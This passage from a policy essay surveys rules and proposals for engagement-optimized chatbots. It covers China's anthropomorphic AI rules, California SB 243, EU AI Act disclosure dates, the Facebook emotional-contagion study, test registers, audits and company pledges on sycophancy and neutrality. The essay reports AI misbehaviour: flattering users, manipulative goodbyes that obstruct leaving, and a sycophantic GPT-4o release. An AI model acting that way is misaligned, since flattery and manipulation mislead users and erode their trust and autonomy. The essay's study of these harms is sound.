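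China's rules come closest to describing the problem. Five government agencies published them in April 2026, and they took effect on July 15 (Economic Information Daily, *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect*, 2026). According to Latham & Watkins' summary, prohibited conduct includes "excessively catering to users", inducing emotional dependency, damaging users' real relationships, and using emotional manipulation to induce unreasonable decisions that harm users' rights or interests.

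The summary lists catering to users, dependency and damaged relationships as a single item, so it is unclear whether flattery alone is an offense. The rule on leaving is much clearer. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not obstruct the exit by continuing the interaction. A companion chatbot that answered a goodbye with the "one more thing" message from De Freitas and colleagues' experiment would likely break this rule.

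Providers must send regulators a safety assessment before launching such a service, and again when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment includes how the provider handles training data and how long people use the service. Fines are small, from 10,000 to 200,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $30,000), but regulators can also order a provider to stop the service.

The rules exclude customer service and question-answering bots, so the transit chatbot would be exempt. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, an article on making these rules more precise, Dong and Wang (2026) argue that the rules also need to define their central concepts better and make clearer who is responsible. They propose separate duties for direct and indirect providers, and a definition of vulnerable users that includes people's mental state. The broader definition would matter for a loop that singles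 out susceptible people, because many of them are neither children nor elderly.

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must tell people they are talking to AI if a reasonable person could think otherwise, and must have a published protocol for responding to talk of suicide. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. Someone harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

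An earlier version of the bill would also have required operators to take reasonable steps to prevent bots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals to increase engagement, and to submit to regular outside audits. Legislators removed both provisions before the bill passed. The final law therefore addresses some of the worst results of optimizing for engagement but does not restrict the optimization itself. Like the Chinese rules, it exempts bots that only do customer service.

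Xin (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, compares China's draft rules with the New York and California laws and attributes the difference to two views of the user. In Xin's account, American law leaves the relationship to the user's own choice and intervenes only in extreme cases such as self-harm, while China treats users as vulnerable and builds social values into the design. The description of American law fits SB 243 fairly well. But the Chinese approach also gives regulators a great deal of influence over what a chatbot says, since the same list of prohibited conduct includes content that violates "socialist core values". Another country could adopt the ban on clingy goodbyes without the rest.

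### What people must be told

NPR reported in July 2026 that campaigns in California and North Dakota must disclose in the first message if a virtual assistant is texting a voter. New Jersey was considering requiring campaigns to disclose when they use generative AI to give voters election information. California's original bot law, in force since 2019, also covers bots that try to sell things, but it applies only if whoever runs the bot intends to mislead people about what it is.

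The EU has broader duties, although it has changed the timetable. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that an amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed the AI Act's rules for "high-risk" systems but left the main transparency duties on schedule. The Act counts systems meant to influence how people vote as high-risk, so the delay matters for campaign bots. The dates for companies already operating are now:

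| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on harmful manipulation | February 2, 2025 |
| Telling people they are talking to AI, and labelling deepfakes and some published text | August 2, 2026 |
| Machine-readable marks on the output of systems that were on the market before August 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
| High-risk duties, including for systems meant to influence votes | December 2, 2027 |

The third date comes from the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations* (2026). Breaking the transparency rules can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, according to the Commission's *Safer and more transparent AI* (2026).

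The notice can be short. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), one prominent notice before the first interaction is usually enough. Riskier uses, such as companions, health advice and complaints handling, will probably need reminders. A line in the terms and conditions doesn't count, and neither does calling the chatbot an "assistant". An AI agent that contacts people must also disclose whom it acts for, which would rule out a network of fake citizens like the one GoLaxy planned.

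Under these rules, the transit agency has to tell riders that it is using AI, but not what it is optimizing, which version they are seeing, or that it measures their reactions.

The labelling rule for text doesn't cover private conversations either. If the agency posts an AI-written explanation of the fare rise on its website, it has to label the text as AI-generated unless a person has reviewed the substance and someone takes editorial responsibility. The European Commission doesn't count a chatbot's answer to one user as published, so the same explanation in a chat needs only the general notice that the chatbot is AI. The stricter rule therefore applies only to the website version, which journalists can already read.

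A web page loses its exemption from labeling if software makes substantive changes to the text after an editor has approved it. An agency that let an algorithm keep rewriting its fare page to reduce complaints would have to label the page or have someone review every version. This is a useful safeguard because a reviewer might notice that the new version no longer mentioned the shortfall.

Disclosure also seems to have little effect on persuasion. Labelling sponsored books and warning shoppers that the assistant might promote them made no clear difference to what they chose, and personality-tailored ads kept an advantage even when people were warned about them. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, a 2025 experiment with about 1,600 Americans, Gallegos and colleagues found that labels changed who people thought had written a policy argument but not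 how much it persuaded them. People still have a reason to want the notice, since it tells them they aren't texting with a volunteer, but it is a weak defense against manipulation. Josh Justice of Peerly argues that a disclaimer could also defeat the purpose of texting voters if it puts people off replying.

In the United States, such rules also have to survive First Amendment challenges. The Supreme Court struck down an Ohio ban on anonymous campaign leaflets in 1995, but it upheld disclaimers on campaign ads in 2010. A one-line notice identifying a bot looks more like a disclaimer, since the campaign can still say whatever it likes. Limits on the optimization would be harder to defend. In 2011 the court struck down a Vermont law that stopped drug companies from using pharmacy records to tailor sales pitches to doctors, and a ban on testing campaign messages could fail for similar reasons.

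This objection is much weaker for the transit agency, because the First Amendment protects private speakers from the government and generally doesn't protect a city agency from its own state. A state legislature could order public bodies to publish every change to their chatbots, with little risk of losing in court.

### Experiments on users

A Facebook experiment strongly influenced the argument over testing messages on people without telling them. For one week in January 2012, the company experimented on the news feeds of 689,003 users, hiding some of their friends' positive posts from one group and some negative posts from another. Software then counted the emotional words in the users' own posts. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published the results in 2014, in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. Users who saw fewer positive posts used about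 one fewer positive word per thousand, and slightly more negative words. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effect.

The effect was tiny, and a word count is a poor measure of mood. But the study caused an outcry because the researchers had not asked the participants, and instead treated acceptance of Facebook's data policy as consent. The journal that published the study later expressed concern that this might not have been fully consistent with the principles of informed consent. It added that Facebook, as a private company, was not obliged to follow the federal rules for research on people.

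Ryan Calo, a law professor, had proposed a remedy the year before in *Consumer Subject Review Boards* (2013). Universities have committees that review experiments on people before they start, and Calo suggested that companies set up small internal versions to check their consumer studies against a set of ethical principles. After the outcry, Facebook introduced an internal review process, which its employees Jackman and Kanerva describe in *Evolving the IRB* (2016).

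A board like this can catch problems that a score misses, but it answers to the company whose product it reviews. OpenAI's Model Behavior team raised the right objection to the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, and the company released it anyway. A review board would need the power to stop a release, and would ideally include some members from outside the company.

US senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Deb Fischer, a Republican, introduced the DETOUR Act in 2019, 2021 and 2023. It would have required online services with more than 100 million users a month to get each user's informed consent before dividing people into groups for behavioral or psychological experiments, and to get an independent review board's approval for the research. None of the three versions became law.

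The consent requirement is the weakest part of the DETOUR Act. It applies only when a company divides people into groups, so a company that changes a message for everyone wouldn't need consent. OpenAI would have needed consent for its small test of the GPT-4o update but not for the release to everyone. Companies might respond by releasing more changes without testing them first, which would leave them knowing less about the harm they cause.

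People seem to share this bias against tests, which the bioethicist Michelle Meyer calls the "A/B illusion". In *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (2019), Meyer, Heck and colleagues report 16 studies with 5,873 participants. Participants often disapproved of a randomized comparison even though they didn't mind either option being imposed on everyone. Facebook's study illustrates why this matters. A researcher on the study said the company wanted to know whether friends' posts were making people feel worse or driving them away, and without an experiment it would have had to guess.

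This defense works best for tests designed to detect harm. Facebook's experiment measured users' feelings, if crudely, but a test that counts only clicks or orders can't show that customers regret their purchases. A better rule might therefore exempt small tests and require large tests and full releases to include at least one measure of the user's interests. For the transit agency, that measure could be a question asking riders why the fare went up.

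In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information about their companion chatbots. It asked how they make money from engagement, how they test for harm before and after release, and how they use what people tell the chatbots. The inquiry is a study and doesn't require the companies to change anything. The FTC opened a similar study of social media and video services in December 2020 and took almost four years to produce a report.

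### Opening the loop to inspection

Several proposals would let outsiders see how a deployer changes its messages. The DETOUR Act contained an early form of *test register*. At least every 90 days, a large service would have had to disclose its experiments on engagement and sales to the public, and tell users which ones they had been part of. An entry for the transit agency might look like this:

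| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Versions | A, shortfall first; B, trains first |
| Conversations | 20,000 each |
| Measure | Thumbs-up |
| Result | A 5.0%, B 5.6% |
| Decision | Keep B |
| Checked riders' understanding? | No |

The last line would probably interest a journalist most. The register would also preserve messages that the agency has since replaced.

Campaigns would object that a register would reveal their strategy to opponents and burden small teams. Revealing strategy is a real problem, but a campaign could file its tests confidentially with an election authority, which would publish them after the vote. Filing should take little extra work, since testing software already records almost everything in the table. A size threshold like the one in the DETOUR Act would also help small teams. Larger campaigns gain disproportionately from testing, so a rule that applied only to them would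 still cover most of the benefit.

According to 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*, David Rand, who has studied both ad targeting and AI persuasion, suggests that campaign finance law should provide more transparency about campaigns' use of AI, including bots that canvass voters. Regulators already collect campaigns' spending reports, so they could add a line for AI conversations without creating a new institution. The reports would then show who paid for a bot but not what the bot said.

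Publishing changes to a chatbot's instructions is easier still. Anthropic does this for its own app, and xAI began posting Grok's system prompts in May 2025, after the "white genocide" episode. xAI still added bad instructions that July, but because the prompts were public, outsiders could see the line about being "politically incorrect" and connect it with Grok's answers. A published prompt doesn't show what a model has learned in training, so this proposal works best for deployers like the transit agency, who change only the prompt.

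Accuracy checks before release, like those at GOV.UK Chat, would help users more than most disclosure rules. Dong and Wang want China to add a risk evaluation before launch, and the AI Act's high-risk rules will require an appropriate level of accuracy from systems meant to influence votes, though only from December 2027. The main difficulty is that a single check at launch provides little information about a chatbot that its owner retrains every five hours, so every update has to include a check.

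Outside audits address a different weakness: companies usually evaluate their own systems. In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Raji, Xu and colleagues propose a system of independent, accredited auditors with an oversight board, partly to keep companies from choosing a friendly auditor. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue that auditors also need access to the model's internals and to documents about its training. The case for this access is especially strong here because auditors can find out whether a chatbot gives different users different facts by posing as those users, but they need the training records to determine whether training on user reactions caused the difference.

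Researchers without an official role need legal protection as well as data. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues ask AI companies to promise not to sue or ban people who test their systems in good faith. Without that promise, a researcher who opens 50 accounts posing as commuters and tourists could lose them all for breaking the terms of service. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to give vetted researchers access to data for studying risks to society. That law could let researchers study the loop at a company like Meta, but it wouldn't cover a city's chatbot or a texting company with a few campaigns as clients.

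Access to logs creates its own privacy problem, because conversations contain things people wouldn't tell a researcher. Auditors could run their queries on the company's computers and take away only totals, but they would miss some harms to very small groups, as Clio's analysts do.

### What companies have promised

After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI reported in its August 2025 documentation for GPT-5 that sycophantic answers on an internal test had fallen from 14.5% to under 6%. In early measurements of live use, they fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users, compared with the latest GPT-4o. These are large improvements, and live figures are more informative than results from a fixed set of test questions. But OpenAI designed and carried out the measurements itself, and other organizations can't repeat those from live use.

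OpenAI has a more mixed record of keeping its promise to announce even subtle changes. In early September 2025, it said it would soon start sending some sensitive conversations to a different model. When it began doing so later that month, the app didn't notify people at the moment of the switch, and many learned of it because the replies sounded different.

Several companies have also published tests of political neutrality. In October 2025 OpenAI described a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded from different political angles. It reported 30% less bias in GPT-5 than in earlier models and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers showed any sign of political bias. A month later, Anthropic published a test that pairs requests from opposing sides and compares how well a model handles each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was even-handed on 94% of the pairs, slightly behind Google's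 Gemini 2.5 Pro at 97% and Grok 4 at 96%.

Anthropic released its test for others to use, so this promise is easier to check than OpenAI's live figures. Grok's high score is a reason for caution, though, because xAI had been adjusting the chatbot's politics only months earlier. A model can treat paired requests evenly and still give slanted answers to ordinary questions. These tests also examine a model as its developer supplies it, but a campaign or agency can then write a system prompt that makes the same model argue for one side.

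The promises on engagement have the least evidence behind them. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI said it cared less about time spent than about whether people leave having done what they came for, and it added reminders to take a break in long sessions. Two months later, the internal memo included a goal for more daily users. The two aims can coexist, because people may return daily to a product that helps them quickly, but they conflict when a more flattering version brings people back more often, as HH did. An outsider would need to see the measures OpenAI used to choose between the candidates for each release to know which aim takes priority.
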